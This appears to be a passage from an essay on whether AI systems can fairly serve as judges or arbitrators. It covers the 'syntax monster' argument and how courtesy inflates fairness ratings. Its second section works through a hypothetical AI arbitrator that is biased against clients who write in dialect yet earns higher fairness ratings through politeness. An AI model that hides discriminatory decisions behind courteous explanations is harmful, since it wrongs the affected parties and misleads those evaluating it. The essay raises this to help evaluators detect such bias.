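Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI should not replace a judge even if their decisions are indistinguishable. He imagines a "syntax monster" that uses patterns in earlier texts to predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. It rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings. When asked why, it can answer only that patterns of characters in other documents made this text likely. That may explain where the ruling came from, but it gives Tom no reason to pay.

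Ebrahimi Afrouzi says this would not matter if the monster were replacing an economist, because a market forecast only has to be right, while a judge also has to decide for the right kind of reason. He limits the argument to AI that works from statistical correlations, and concludes that improving this technology cannot solve the problem. If he is right, even a perfect accuracy score or a perfect result on Volokh's test would not be enough.

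The argument is strongest against a system that outputs only a predicted winner. If software told the client that people with files like hers lose 83 percent of the time, she could fairly reply that nobody had considered her case. The argument is less convincing against an LLM that can answer her objections and change its decision when a relevant fact changes. Showing that an LLM works by correlation doesn't settle whether it has reasons, just as describing a human judge's decision entirely in terms of cells and electrical signals wouldn't prove that the judge had none. The thought experiment stipulates that the monster lacks reasons, but whether an LLM is like the monster is the point in dispute.

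An evaluator can test part of this by removing a fact that the award calls decisive, such as the contractor's recommendation of the brittle tile. GPT-5 passed a similar test in the accident case. Posner's doubts about whether stated reasons are the real ones apply to human judges too. But a model could respond correctly to every change and still be only predicting in Ebrahimi Afrouzi's sense, so experiments are unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

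His objection has less force in arbitration than in court. Two companies might knowingly agree to pay the amount given in a reliable forecast of an arbitrator's ruling, much as they might agree to accept a surveyor's valuation. However, a client who never noticed the clause has not knowingly agreed to it.

### High ratings for a biased arbitrator

Having a chance to speak can make a procedure seem fairer even when it can't change the outcome. In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), students who could comment on a work target only after the experimenter had set it rated the procedure as fairer than students who had no say, but as less fair than students who spoke before the decision.

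Courtesy can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues cite Fogg and Nass's finding that people respond favourably to computers that flatter them. Students also trusted Bergen and Kraus's overly agreeable AI mediator. Another study cited by Chen and colleagues found that people rate a computer more gently when the computer itself asks for the rating, so an AI arbitrator should not run its own satisfaction survey.

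These effects could easily hide a bias. Suppose a curt but impartial AI rules for half of the clients who write in dialect. The winners rate its fairness 5 out of 7 and the losers rate it 3, for an average of 4.0. A second AI is biased against dialect and rules for only 40 percent of the same clients, but it gives everyone a hearing and a clear explanation. This raises each rating by half a point, about as much as the two features together raised the AI's ratings in the bail story, so its average is 0.4 × 5.5 + 0.6 × 3.5, or 4.3. On average, these clients rate the biased AI as fairer because none of them can see how it would have treated someone else.

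People notice prejudice when it shows in the conversation. A 2025 study by Petzel and Sowerby, cited in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026), found that prejudiced interactions with LLMs made members of stigmatised groups trust them less. But an AI can write respectfully to every client and still decide against some of them too often. A low fairness rating doesn't prove that a system is biased either, because Newman and colleagues' participants disliked algorithms even where these could reduce human bias.

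*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that counting each party's speaking time is not enough to establish that a trial was fair, because a fair trial also requires an impartial judge and usually some way to challenge a mistake. A forum can use a satisfaction survey to find faults worth fixing, such as an AI that sounds cold or gives confusing explanations.

A forum could test whether its survey ratings reflect an arbitrator's bias. It would recruit volunteers for invented disputes with small cash prizes and tell them beforehand that some of the arbitrators may be unfair. It would then randomly assign each volunteer an AI arbitrator that is either impartial or deliberately biased, and either courteous or curt. If courtesy raises the ratings and bias barely lowers them, good ratings from real parties are weak evidence that the forum's arbitrator is impartial.
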